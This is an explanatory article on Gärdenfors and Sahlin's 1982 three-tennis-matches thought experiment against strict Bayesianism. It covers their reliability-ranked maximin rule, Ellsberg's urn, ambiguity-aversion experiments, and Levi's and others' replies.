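# Gärdenfors and Sahlin's three tennis matches: equal probabilities resting on unequal evidence

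## What are the three tennis matches, and what do they count against?

The three tennis matches are a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are uncertain what will result. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, philosophers at Lund University in Sweden, introduced it in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, a paper published in the journal *Synthese* in 1982 and reprinted in the anthology *Decision, Probability and Utility* in 1988. A woman called Miss Julie is invited to bet on three matches. She thinks the two players in each match are equally likely to win, but her evidence for this differs greatly from match to match. Gärdenfors and Sahlin hold that she can reasonably bet on one match and not on the other two. If they are right, a widely held theory of rational choice is wrong or at least incomplete.

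### The theory under attack

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is as likely as not. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. A bet that gains 3 units of utility with probability 1/4 and loses 1 unit with probability 3/4 has an expected utility of 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0, the same as not betting.

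Strict Bayesianism joins two claims. The first is that a rational person's beliefs fit one probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each way things might turn out. The second is that she should choose the option with the highest expected utility by that distribution. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "probabilism" for the demand that credences obey the rules of probability and "MEU Principle" for the demand about choice. A critic could drop one and keep the other, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin revise both.

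They conclude from the two claims together that a strict Bayesian should make two decisions in the same way if the probabilities and utilities are the same, regardless of how she arrived at the probabilities or how much evidence she had for them.

### The matches and the argument

Miss Julie is very well informed about match A. She knows both players' earlier results, has watched them several times, and knows their present form and the conditions they will play in. From this she expects a very even match that luck will decide.

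In match B, she has never heard of either player and has no other information that would help her pick a winner.

Match C is like match B, except that Miss Julie has heard that one of the two players is excellent and the other is an amateur, so people who know them regard the result as a foregone conclusion. She has no idea which is which.

Pressed for a probability, she gives each player a 50% chance in all three matches. The argument then runs as follows.

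1. In each match, Miss Julie's credence that a given player will win is 0.5.
2. The bets on the three matches have the same stakes.
3. So, by strict Bayesianism, she should treat the three bets alike.
4. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to bet on match A and to decline B and C.
5. So strict Bayesianism leaves out something that properly bears on her choice.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, a judgement about a case that Gärdenfors and Sahlin do not derive from anything more basic. A reader who finds the refusal of B and C merely timid will not be persuaded by the rest of the argument.

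Step 3 needs a small repair. Suppose each bet gains g units of utility if Miss Julie's player wins and loses l units if he loses. With a credence of 0.5, the expected utility is (g − l)/2 in every match. At even stakes, g equals l and the expected utility is zero, so a strict Bayesian is indifferent, and Miss Julie can bet on A and skip the others without breaking any rule. If g is smaller than l, she should decline all three bets, and her mistake would be to bet on A. Declining B and C goes against the theory only if g is larger than l, because the odds are then better than even and a strict Bayesian should accept all three bets.

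So the example has force only for favourable bets, which also makes step 4 a little harder to accept than it first looks. Turning down match B seems prudent enough at odds slightly better than even, but not when she stands to win a thousand times what she might lose.

Ordinary caution about money cannot explain the pattern either. If losing $100 hurts Miss Julie more than winning $100 pleases her, her utilities already reflect that, and do so equally in all three matches. The difference between match A and matches B and C must therefore lie in what she knows about them.

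### Why the Dutch book argument does not settle it

The best-known defence of the view that a rational person has a single probability distribution is the Dutch book argument, which links credences to betting prices. A bet on a statement H with stake S costs the buyer qS and pays S if H is true; the fraction q is the betting quotient. *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996) explains that, by the usual convention, a person's credence in H is the quotient at which she would be indifferent between taking either side of the bet.

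A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one party a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.02 on a pair of bets certain to return $1. The encyclopedia's separate entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that anyone whose betting quotients break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book.

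Gärdenfors and Sahlin do not dispute the theorem, but they object to its assumption that a person will take one side or the other of any bet. Under this assumption, if she refuses to bet on a player at certain odds, she must be ready to bet against him at the reverse odds. They think this is too much to require. People often want neither side because they do not trust the probabilities they would be betting on.

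Match B shows how much the Dutch book argument depends on assuming one price per ticket, for both buying and selling. Suppose Miss Julie would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the first player wins for 30 cents or less, and would sell one for 70 cents or more. Between those prices she prefers to do nothing. She has the same two prices for a ticket on the second player. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most 60 cents for a certain dollar. If she sells both, she takes in at least $1.40 and pays out $1. A bookmaker can't lock her into a loss either way. He could if she were also willing to sell at 30 cents, because he could then buy both tickets from her for 60 cents and collect a dollar. The Dutch book argument gives someone with one price per ticket a good reason to make her prices add up to a dollar, but it doesn't give her a reason to have one price per ticket in the first place.

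This removes one argument for strict Bayesianism but doesn't refute it. A Bayesian can still say that Miss Julie ought to have a single price, and look for another argument to support that claim.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin trace her reluctance to the quality of her information, not to any difficulty in finding out her own credence. *Unreliable probabilities*, their 1988 introduction to the part of the anthology that contains the paper, separates the problem of measuring a credence from that of the quality of the information behind it. Someone could be quite clear about their credence in a bus strike in Verona next month and still have very little to base it on, compared with the draw of a ball from an urn. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who criticised their theory in the same issue of *Synthese*, agreed that such reluctance need not come from uncertainty about one's own credence. As the Stanford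 Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, refusing to settle on a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. The mathematician I. J. Good's view, by contrast, is often read as saying that a precise probability sits inside a "black box" to which the person has only imperfect access, according to the *Historical appendix* to the encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities.

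### A set of distributions, ranked by reliability

Gärdenfors and Sahlin replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions and a ranking of them. The set contains every epistemically possible distribution, meaning every one that is consistent with what the decision maker knows. The ranking orders these by epistemic reliability, or how well information supports each one. Gärdenfors and Sahlin write reliability as a number, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they need only an ordering.

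A match has only two outcomes, so the probability p that the first player wins determines each distribution. A curve can therefore represent Miss Julie's state of belief about a match, with p on the horizontal axis and reliability on the vertical axis.

For match A the curve has one sharp peak at 0.5, because her information supports an even match and counts heavily against a lopsided one. For match B the curve is nearly flat, because she has no more reason to rely on one value of p than on another. For match C the curve is a U with peaks at 0 and 1, because she has good reason to think the match is one-sided. Her credence in match C is still 0.5, as in the other two, even though the distributions near 0.5 are the ones she should trust least.

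Gärdenfors and Sahlin say little about where the reliability numbers come from. One later proposal, which the encyclopedia credits to Cattaneo (2008), is to rate a distribution by how probable it makes the evidence the person has. Some invented records show how this would produce the three shapes.

- **Match A:** the players have met twenty times and won ten each. The probability of such a sequence is p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰, which is highest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7 it is about 17% of the highest value, and if the players had split a hundred meetings evenly it would be under 0.02%.
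- **Match B:** there is no record at all, every value of p fits equally well, and the curve is flat.
- **Match C:** Miss Julie hears that one player has won all ten of their meetings, but not which one. The probability of that is p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 1 at either end of the scale and 1/512 in the middle.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin propose a decision rule that uses this ranking. Miss Julie sets aside the distributions she finds too unreliable, works out each option's lowest expected utility under the rest, and picks the option for which that minimum is highest.

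### Popper's penny, Keynes's weight and Peirce's two numbers

The idea that a probability can stay the same while the evidence behind it grows is much older than 1982, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin cite several earlier versions. The closest is Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence" of 1958, which Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, quotes at length. On the subjective view, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, one may give an untested penny a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on some future toss. If a report then shows that almost exactly half of a million tosses landed heads, the probability is still 1/2. Popper concluded that, for a subjectivist, the report has to count as irrelevant to the future toss, and that the degree of rational belief is the same with a million observations as with none. He found this absurd and took it as a reason to give up the subjective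 view altogether.

The untested penny corresponds to match B and the tested one to match A. Popper's conclusion was much more sweeping than that of Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who still treat probability as a matter of what a person believes and knows. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote to Popper that year that he saw no paradox, since the two states of belief give different probabilities for two heads in a row. Stigler firmly agrees with Savage. It is harder to say whether such a reply also works for bets on a single tennis match.

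John Maynard Keynes had called the missing quantity "weight" in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, probability reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight reflects the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on his account it always adds weight. He compared drawing from an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with drawing from an urn where the proportion is unknown. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 in both cases, but it has more weight in the first.

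Keynes was unsure whether weight mattered in practice. "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it", he wrote at the start of the chapter. He later granted that weight plausibly ought to affect what people do, but found it difficult to think of a clear example. The three matches seem like an attempt to supply one. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), Keynes returned to the idea in his *General Theory*, where he distinguished "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and referred readers to the old chapter.

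Charles Sanders Peirce made the same point in the 1870s with a bag of beans. If we draw two beans, one black and one white, we have some slight reason to think the next is as likely to be black as white. If we draw a thousand and half are black, we have a very good reason. Peirce inferred that we need two numbers to express a proper state of belief, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought it makes no sense to call the chance even when we have no knowledge at all. On that view, the argument of the three matches would fail at its first step, because Miss Julie should not say 50% about match B.

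All three older examples contrast a lot of evidence with a little, as matches A and B do, and none contains anything like match C. Miss Julie has certainly learned something about match C, but it is unclear whether she has more evidence there than in match B. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, doubts that weight always rises with new evidence. For example, you might know that an urn holds 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so that blue has a probability of 0.1. If you then learn that the draw will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue is somewhere between 0.2 and 1, you know more than before but can say less precisely how probable blue is.

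Peden defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's measure of weight, which is 1 minus the width of the interval of probabilities that the evidence supports. By this measure, match A has a weight close to 1, while B and C both have a weight of 0 because their intervals run from 0 to 1. B and C would then have the same credence and the same weight, Peirce's two numbers, although Miss Julie knows something about C that she does not know about B. The reliability ranking does distinguish them. It is less clear whether the extra detail should ever change a bet, since in the example she turns down both.

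## How does Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule choose between bets?

Miss Julie first sets a level of reliability and keeps the probability distributions that reach it, which form the retained set. She then finds each option's lowest expected utility over that set and picks the option whose lowest is highest.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin call the second step the maximin criterion for expected utilities, or MMEU. It goes back to Gärdenfors's *Forecasts, decisions and uncertain probabilities* (1979). The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler later derived a rule of the same form from axioms about preference. But their set of distributions is derived from the person's preferences, without ranking distributions by reliability, so the first step distinguishes Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory from theirs.

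### Why caution means a lower level

Setting a higher level of reliability means keeping fewer distributions, and so ignoring more of what might be true. Adding a distribution to the retained set can lower a bet's minimum expected utility or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A cautious person therefore sets a low level, keeps many distributions, and turns down more bets than a bold person, who sets a high level. Gärdenfors and Sahlin compare the bold person to drivers who know that their brake fluid might be low, and that this would be dangerous, but ignore the possibility and set off without checking.

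Gärdenfors and Sahlin say that an agent who leaves out possible distributions takes an epistemic risk. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, distinguishes this from pragmatic risk, the risk of a bad outcome. Miss Julie chooses how much epistemic risk to take, and the amount may vary from one decision to another. She has no such freedom over pragmatic risk, because MMEU requires everyone to judge an option by its lowest expected utility.

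### The bet on the first server

Gärdenfors and Sahlin offer Miss Julie the same bet on each match. She wins 30 if the player who serves first wins the match, and loses 20 if the other player wins. They treat the sums as utilities. If p is the probability that the first server wins, the bet's expected utility is

30p − 20(1 − p) = 50p − 20.

Declining is worth 0. At p = 0.5 the bet is worth 5, so a strict Bayesian would accept it on all three matches.

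**Match A.** Miss Julie's information is so good that she retains only p = 0.5. The lowest expected utility is 5, and she accepts.

For match B, she retains three distributions, with p equal to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The expected utilities of the bet are 5, −7.5 and 17.5 respectively. The lowest is −7.5, so she declines the bet.

In Match C, the reliable distributions give probabilities near 0 or 1. If she retains 0.05 and 0.95, for example, the expected utilities are −17.5 and 27.5, and she declines. Her credence of 0.5 is not in the retained set.

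Since 50p − 20 is zero at p = 0.4, she should accept the bet in any of the three matches only if the lowest retained probability is at least 0.4; at exactly 0.4, the rule leaves her indifferent. For a bet that gains g or loses l, the lowest retained probability must be at least l/(g + l). Better odds lower this threshold, but if she retains a distribution on which her player is certain to lose, she should refuse the bet however large the prize.

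The rule also lets her decline both sides of a bet, which was not possible under the Dutch book argument. In the mirror-image bet on match B, she wins 30 if the second player wins and loses 20 otherwise. The distribution with p = 0.75 gives the second player only a 0.25 chance, so the minimum expected utility of this bet is also −7.5 and she declines it. She would accept both bets as a package, because together they pay 10 whoever wins.

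### Measuring what she leaves out

Gärdenfors and Sahlin suggest a measure of the epistemic risk she takes:

R = 1 − (total reliability of the retained set ÷ total reliability of all possible distributions).

R is 0 when she keeps everything and approaches 1 as she throws out more of the total.

Some invented figures show how R and the level work together. Suppose each match has only five possible distributions, with p equal to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their reliabilities, in that order, are 0, 1, 18, 1 and 0 for match A; 3, 4, 6, 4 and 3 for match B; and 6, 3, 2, 3 and 6 for match C. Each match's reliabilities add up to 20. The table gives the result of the 30/20 bet at three levels.

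| Level | Match A | Match B | Match C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps 0.3, 0.5, 0.7; minimum −5; R = 0; declines | keeps all five; minimum −15; R = 0; declines | keeps all five; minimum −15; R = 0; declines |
| 4 | keeps 0.5; minimum 5; R = 0.1; accepts | keeps 0.3, 0.5, 0.7; minimum −5; R = 0.3; declines | keeps 0.1, 0.9; minimum −15; R = 0.4; declines |
| 5 | keeps 0.5; minimum 5; R = 0.1; accepts | keeps 0.5; minimum 5; R = 0.7; accepts | keeps 0.1, 0.9; minimum −15; R = 0.4; declines |

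Only the middle row gives the pattern that Gärdenfors and Sahlin find reasonable, in which Miss Julie bets on match A alone. If she is very cautious, she declines even match A, and if she is bold, she bets on match B as well. The example therefore shows that someone with her evidence and a moderate attitude to risk may bet on A alone, but not that everyone with her evidence must.

The table also shows that the difference between matches B and C can affect whether she bets, although she turns down both bets in the original story. In match B, raising the level removes the lopsided distributions first, and at some point she accepts. In match C, it removes the balanced ones first and leaves two distributions. Her player almost certainly loses under one of them, so she never accepts, however bold she is. A measure of how much evidence she has could not account for this difference if it gave B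 and C the same score.

This depends on match B's curve being slightly higher in the middle. If the curve were flat, she would keep either all the distributions or none at any level, and she could never get a range of 0.25 to 0.75. So the paper's figures for match B hold only if she trusts the extreme distributions a little less than the others.

R also depends on the sizes of the reliability numbers, whereas the decision rule uses only their order. Adding 10 to every reliability in match B leaves the order unchanged, but it raises the R for keeping the middle three distributions from 0.3 to about 0.37. R is easiest to interpret if a distribution's reliability is the likelihood that it gives the true chances, which is how Weirich reads Gärdenfors and Sahlin. R is then the probability of having left out the true distribution. But that reading makes reliability a second-order probability, a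 probability assigned to a probability distribution, and a strict Bayesian will ask why Miss Julie doesn't use it to average the distributions into one.

### From ignorance to full information

Textbooks usually separate decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not, and give different rules for each. MMEU covers both as limiting cases.

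Under total ignorance, every distribution is possible and all are equally reliable, so Miss Julie retains them all. For each option, one of these distributions gives probability 1 to the worst outcome, so the option's minimum expected utility is the utility of that outcome. Following MMEU therefore means picking the option whose worst outcome is best, which is the old maximin rule.

With full information, only one probability distribution is possible. Each option then has one expected utility, which is also its lowest, so under MMEU she should maximise expected utility. Gärdenfors and Sahlin treat match A as a case of this kind.

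A person can also set the level so high that only one distribution passes. Weirich points out that the theory permits this but in most cases treats it as an extreme epistemic risk. On this view, a strict Bayesian who bets on match B is coherent, but she behaves like someone who has discarded most of the distributions that might be correct, as in the bottom row of the table, where R is 0.7.

Weirich adds a condition that Gärdenfors and Sahlin leave unstated. The outcomes must be basic, meaning that their utilities don't depend on anything still uncertain. Suppose Miss Julie can have 10 for certain or a ticket in a raffle she knows nothing about, which pays 60 or nothing. If she treats getting the ticket as the outcome and values it at 30, based on her credence of 0.5 that it will win, maximin favours the ticket. If she treats the result of the raffle as the outcome, the ticket's worst case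 is 0 and maximin favours the 10. The rule gives a stable answer only if she always describes her options in terms of basic outcomes.

### Ellsberg's urn

Gärdenfors and Sahlin also apply the rule to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball, and you face two choices, with the same prize each time:

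1. a bet on red, or a bet on black;
2. a bet on red or yellow, or a bet on black or yellow.

Many people choose red in the first and black or yellow in the second. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, show why no single distribution allows both choices, whatever the size of the prize. Preferring red to black means giving black a probability below 1/3, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means giving it a probability above 1/3, since yellow wins either bet.

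Suppose you retain every mix from 0 to 60 black balls. The lowest expected utilities, as fractions of the prize, are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Under MMEU, you choose red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as people do.

You don't have to retain every mix to get the popular pattern. If black's retained probability runs from a to b, the minimum for black is a, and the minimum for "red or yellow" is 1 − b. The rule picks red in the first choice if a is below 1/3, and "black or yellow" in the second if b is above 1/3. So the rule gives that pattern for anyone who retains some mixes with fewer than 30 black balls and some with more. This is a strong result for MMEU, because the pattern follows from the vagueness alone, without depending on a carefully chosen level of reliability.

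### Do people bet this way?

A theory of how Miss Julie should choose could be right even if most people chose otherwise. But this theory starts from a judgement about what seems reasonable, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin took evidence about behaviour seriously. In *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), they compared the theory with experiments on ambiguity, the psychologists' usual word for uncertainty about a probability.

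Some of the evidence came from Sahlin's own work with Robert Goldsmith. They asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events, say how reliable each estimate was, and then choose between lottery tickets that paid out on those events. Among tickets with the same estimated probability, people tended to prefer the one with the more reliable estimate, except when the probability was fairly low. Sahlin and Goldsmith (1983), in *The role of second-order probabilities in decision making*, summarise two studies of how people ranked three types of bet. Most participants fitted one of two models that include the reliability of an estimate.

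The exception for low probabilities is hard to explain with MMEU. If a ticket carries no possible loss, its minimum is the prize times its lowest retained probability. Suppose two such tickets offer the same prize, one with a known chance of 0.1 and the other with a retained range around 0.1. The first has the higher minimum, so MMEU ranks it higher, just as it would at 0.5. Gärdenfors and Sahlin accept that MMEU does not explain all the results.

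A later experiment suggests one explanation. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, describe an unpublished study by Parayre and Kahneman in which 58 people chose between bets to win $100. When one bet had a 50% chance of winning and the other a chance somewhere between 0 and 100%, 60% chose the clear bet and 26% the vague one. When the chances were 7.5% and somewhere between 0 and 15%, only 12% chose the clear bet and 74% the vague one. But people asked to judge the probability of such events tended to rate the vague event as more probable when the chances were low. The bettors may therefore have chosen the vague bet because they thought it likelier to win, not because they liked vagueness. If so, they didn't see the two bets as equally probable, and the result is weaker evidence about MMEU than it first seems.

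### What people pay to avoid a vague bet

Becker and Brownson (1964), in *What Price Ambiguity?*, measured how much people would give up to avoid ambiguity. According to Camerer and Weber, about half the people tested showed an aversion to ambiguity in a preliminary Ellsberg problem, and only they went on to the main experiment. There they chose between pairs of urns that differed in how widely the number of red balls might vary, and one choice was played for $1. They always chose the less ambiguous urn. On average, they gave up 72% of the bet's expected value to draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls out of 100 when the other urn might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and 28% when it held between 40 and 60.

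MMEU can explain the first figure. Someone who gives up 72% is treating the vague urn as if it had a 14% chance of winning, and a person who set aside only the most extreme mixes might do that. The second figure is too large for MMEU to explain. At worst the other urn holds 40 red balls, which makes it worth 20% less than the urn with 50, so even a person who considered every possible mix should give up no more than 20%. With a $1 prize, ordinary caution about money is unlikely to explain the rest. These people seem to have disliked the vagueness itself, in addition to the worst chance it allowed.

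### Betting on what one knows

Heath and Tversky's own experiments are more like the tennis bets, because they concern football, politics and general knowledge, where nobody can work out the probabilities by counting balls in an urn. Heath and Tversky argue that people like to bet on subjects where they feel competent. Someone who knows the subject can take credit for a win and blame a loss on bad luck, while someone who doesn't gets no credit for a win and looks foolish after a loss.

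In Heath and Tversky's first experiment, 55 students answered 30 four-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They could then bet on their answer or on a lottery with the same probability of winning. When their confidence was 50% or less, they bet on their answer less than a third of the time. When it was 75% or more, students playing for money bet on their answer 55% of the time, and the others did so 69% of the time. Heath and Tversky conclude that these results rule out a general aversion to ambiguity, which they think Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory implies.

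A stronger test used 23 students who knew a lot about football and little about politics, or the reverse. Each student ranked the bets in 20 sets of three. Every set had one bet on a prediction in the subject the student knew well, one on a prediction in the other subject and one on a lottery, all with the same stated probability. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.64 for the subject the student knew well, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the other subject.

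MMEU explains part of this order. Someone who prefers the strong subject to the weak one is choosing as Miss Julie does between matches A and B. But MMEU doesn't explain the lottery's place in the order. If the lottery's chance of winning is p, its minimum is p times the prize. A bet on the person's own judgement, with the same p somewhere in its retained range, has a minimum no higher than that. So MMEU allows a tie between match A and a fair coin, but it can't explain a clear preference for match A, whatever level of reliability Miss Julie sets.

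The students' preference for betting on their strong subject is hard to defend. Those bets won 60% of the time, against 69% for the lottery and 64% for the weak subject, so the preference cost them about 15% of their expected earnings. Feeling well informed also made them more overconfident in their probabilities for the strong subject than for the weak one. Miss Julie could make the same mistake when she settles on a single distribution for match A.

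Another of their experiments fits MMEU better. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true, and no student priced both a statement and its opposite. Under MMEU, if the retained probabilities run from a to b, a bet on the statement is worth a times the prize and a bet against it is worth 1 − b times the prize. The two bets together are worth 1 − (b − a) times the prize, so a wider range means a lower total. The students paid $7.12 on average for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, which is what MMEU would predict for ranges about 5 and 20 percentage points wide. But they also priced a coin toss at $7, and a coin has no such range, so some of the shortfall must have another cause. *Judged knowledge and ambiguity aversion* found the same link using general knowledge questions, where the total value people put on a bet and its opposite depended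 on how much they felt they knew.

Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) later objected that earlier tests had mixed up ambiguity with personal control and with the source of the uncertainty. They separated these in three experiments and found that competence and aversion to ambiguity had separate effects. In one experiment, people preferred a clear chance bet to an ambiguous bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about that ability.

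How an experimenter presents the bets also matters. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people were averse to ambiguity when they compared a clear bet with a vague one, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they judged either bet alone. Readers of Gärdenfors and Sahlin meet all three matches together, with the well-understood one first, and might be less reluctant to bet on match B if they had never heard of match A. Under MMEU, however, match B has a minimum expected utility of −7.5 whether or not match A is on offer.

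People's choices may also depend on who else has the information. In the usual Ellsberg experiment somebody knows what is in the urn, and people have good reason not to bet against someone who knows more. When Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed that imbalance but kept the ambiguity, people preferred the ambiguous bet. Miss Julie has the same worry about match C, where others regard the result as a foregone conclusion.

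It is also unclear how many people share her reluctance. Camerer and Weber report that only 10% of 35 business executives in a 1968 study showed Ellsberg's pattern, though almost half avoided ambiguity when the choice was about investing in foreign countries. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, a large majority were neutral between clear and ambiguous bets, and few were consistently averse to ambiguity.

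## Can a single probability explain why the matches differ?

A strict Bayesian can agree that Miss Julie's evidence differs from match to match and still deny that she needs more than one probability distribution, because she could average the distributions into one, weighting each by its reliability rating. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, based an objection to Gärdenfors and Sahlin on this idea, although he, like them, rejected strict Bayesianism.

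### Levi's collapse argument

Suppose Miss Julie thinks that the right credence in a win by player 1 in match C is either 0.9 or 0.1, but she isn't sure which. If she treats these as she would any two rival claims, she has some credence in each. Let x be her second-order probability that 0.9 is right, which leaves 1 − x for 0.1. If she became certain that 0.9 was right, she would adopt it, and the same goes for 0.1. By the rules of probability, her credence in a win by player 1 is then

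0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

At x = 0.5 this comes to 0.5. For any x between 0 and 1, the result lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, so she had already ruled it out. If x is 0 or 1, she was never unsure. Starting with every credence from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the average is still one number, and she is no longer undecided between many. Levi credits the point to Max Woodbury, whose version Savage reported in 1954.

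She could also be unsure about x, but a probability distribution over the values of x gives an average x, and the same argument applies to that average. To avoid this, she must stay undecided at every level, and Levi argues that Gärdenfors and Sahlin would then lose their reliability ranking. An average of numbers from 0.1 to 0.9 equals 0.1 only if all the weight is on 0.1. To keep both 0.1 and 0.9 as possible credences, she must therefore allow one weighting that puts everything on 0.1 and another that puts everything on 0.9, and these weightings rank 0.1 and 0.9 in opposite orders.

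This assumes that reliability works like a probability. If it only measured how much information supports a distribution, there would be no weights for averaging the distributions. But then it would be less clear why Miss Julie can safely ignore distributions with low reliability.

In *On second order probabilities and the notion of epistemic risk*, Sahlin (1983) defended second-order probabilities as a useful extension of Bayesian decision theory. Halldén argues in *Weight of Evidence* that the averaging often fails because the two levels rest on different evidence. A doctor quotes a death rate of about 1% for an operation, then adds that the local surgeon has never performed it. The doubt about the 1% comes from the surgeon's inexperience, which the figure doesn't reflect, so the patient should replace the figure rather than average it with something else. That seems right about the surgeon,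 but Miss Julie has no such extra fact about match C.

### Chances and credences

Levi's own remedy is to separate chances from credences. A chance is an objective probability that, regardless of what anyone believes, belongs to a set-up, such as two players meeting on a given court. A claim about a chance is true or false, so Miss Julie can doubt it, think it likely, or reject it and be wrong. A credence, on Levi's view, is neither true nor false, and the only question is whether she may use it to calculate expected utilities. The two can differ. If she knows that the players in match A are evenly matched but that the match will not take place, the chance of player 1 winning such a match is 0.5 and her credence that he will win this one is 0.

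This removes the contradiction. Miss Julie can be unsure whether the chance in match C is 0.9 or 0.1 and still have a credence of 0.5, because 0.5 is not one of the chances she is considering. But it also helps the strict Bayesian, who can be unsure about any number of chances and still have one exact credence.

Readers disagree about whether Gärdenfors and Sahlin's distributions are objective or subjective probabilities. Weirich takes them to be objective. Levi reports in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) that Gärdenfors and Sahlin told him in reply that they meant subjective ones. Levi thought this made their position worse, because each distribution would then be a guess at Miss Julie's single hidden credence. A strict Bayesian can readily accept that reading, and it fits badly with their treatment of Ellsberg's urn.

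Levi also uses the distinction to show that ignorance of the chance is not enough to justify turning down match B. He imagines that tennis ability is genetic, and that a random process fixes the two players' relative abilities so that player 1 is as likely to have a chance p of winning as a chance 1 − p. Miss Julie knows how the process works but nothing about the individual players. She therefore knows that player 1, in a pair produced this way, has a 0.5 chance of winning, so her credence of 0.5 is as well founded as in match A. Levi holds that she should then bet as a strict Bayesian would. The case resembles drawing a coin from a box with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins and tossing it once, and it's hard to see why heads would be a worse bet there than with a fair coin.

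In this version, whether Miss Julie accepts the 30/20 bet under MMEU depends on which chance she uses. If the process gives player 1 either a 0.25 or a 0.75 chance of winning, and she keeps both values, the bet's minimum expected utility is −7.5 and she declines. If she uses player 1's overall chance across the pairs the process produces, which is 0.5, the bet's expected utility is 5 and she accepts.

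In match B as Gärdenfors and Sahlin intended it, she knows of no such process. Under a principle that goes back to Bayes and Laplace, she would treat all the possible chances as equally probable, which gives 0.5 again. Levi denies that reason requires this. In his view, she may adopt 0.5 anyway, choose another number, or keep a range of permissible credences. That range can be much narrower than the range of chances she considers possible. In one of his examples, every chance from 0 to 1 is possible, but she considers only weightings that give each chance between half and one and a half times the weight it would have under an even spread. Her credences that player 1 will win then run only from 3/8 to 5/8.

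### What one result would teach her

A strict Bayesian can also say that Miss Julie should hold her 0.5 more firmly for some matches than for others when she learns something new. Philosophers call this firmness resilience. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, illustrates it with coins. Three heads in a row should leave your credence in another head at 0.5 if you are certain that the coin is fair, but should raise it substantially if you have no idea of the coin's bias.

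The tennis matches show the same thing if each pair plays twice. Suppose that a player's chance of winning is the same both times and that the first result doesn't affect the second. In match A, the chance is 0.5. In match B, Miss Julie spreads her credence evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. In match C, she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. We find her credence in a second win after seeing the first by dividing her credence in two wins by her credence in the first win.

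| Match | Player 1 wins the first meeting | Player 1 wins both | Player 1 wins the second, having won the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The 1/3 for match B is the average of p² as p runs evenly from 0 to 1, and the 0.41 for match C is the average of 0.81 and 0.01. A single probability distribution over pairs of meetings therefore distinguishes all three matches. A Bayesian can give Popper the same reply about the penny.

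But Miss Julie is considering a bet on one meeting, and its expected value depends only on the first column, so the 30/20 bet is still worth 5 in every match.

The other columns would matter if she could wait. Suppose the bet is on the second meeting and she can watch the first before deciding. In match A she learns nothing useful, and the bet is worth 5. In match B it is worth 13.3 if player 1 wins the first meeting and −3.3 if he loses, in which case she declines. Waiting gives her an even chance of 13.3 or nothing, which is worth 6.7. In match C the bet is worth 21 or −11, and waiting is worth 10.5. She should pay up to 1.7 to see the first result in match B, up to 5.5 in match C, and nothing in match A. Halldén describes a similar situation, in which a district attorney has ordered an arrest while twenty witnesses are still waiting to give evidence, any of whom might provide an alibi.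 Even if the attorney's present estimate of guilt is sensible, it may soon change as they testify.

Resilience would also matter if she had to back player 1 in ten meetings at once. If the 30 and 20 are sums of money, then in match A she wins between four and six of the ten bets about two-thirds of the time, which leaves her between 0 and 100 ahead. In match C she can expect to finish roughly 250 ahead or 150 behind. The average is 50 in both cases, but anyone with ordinary caution about money would prefer match A.

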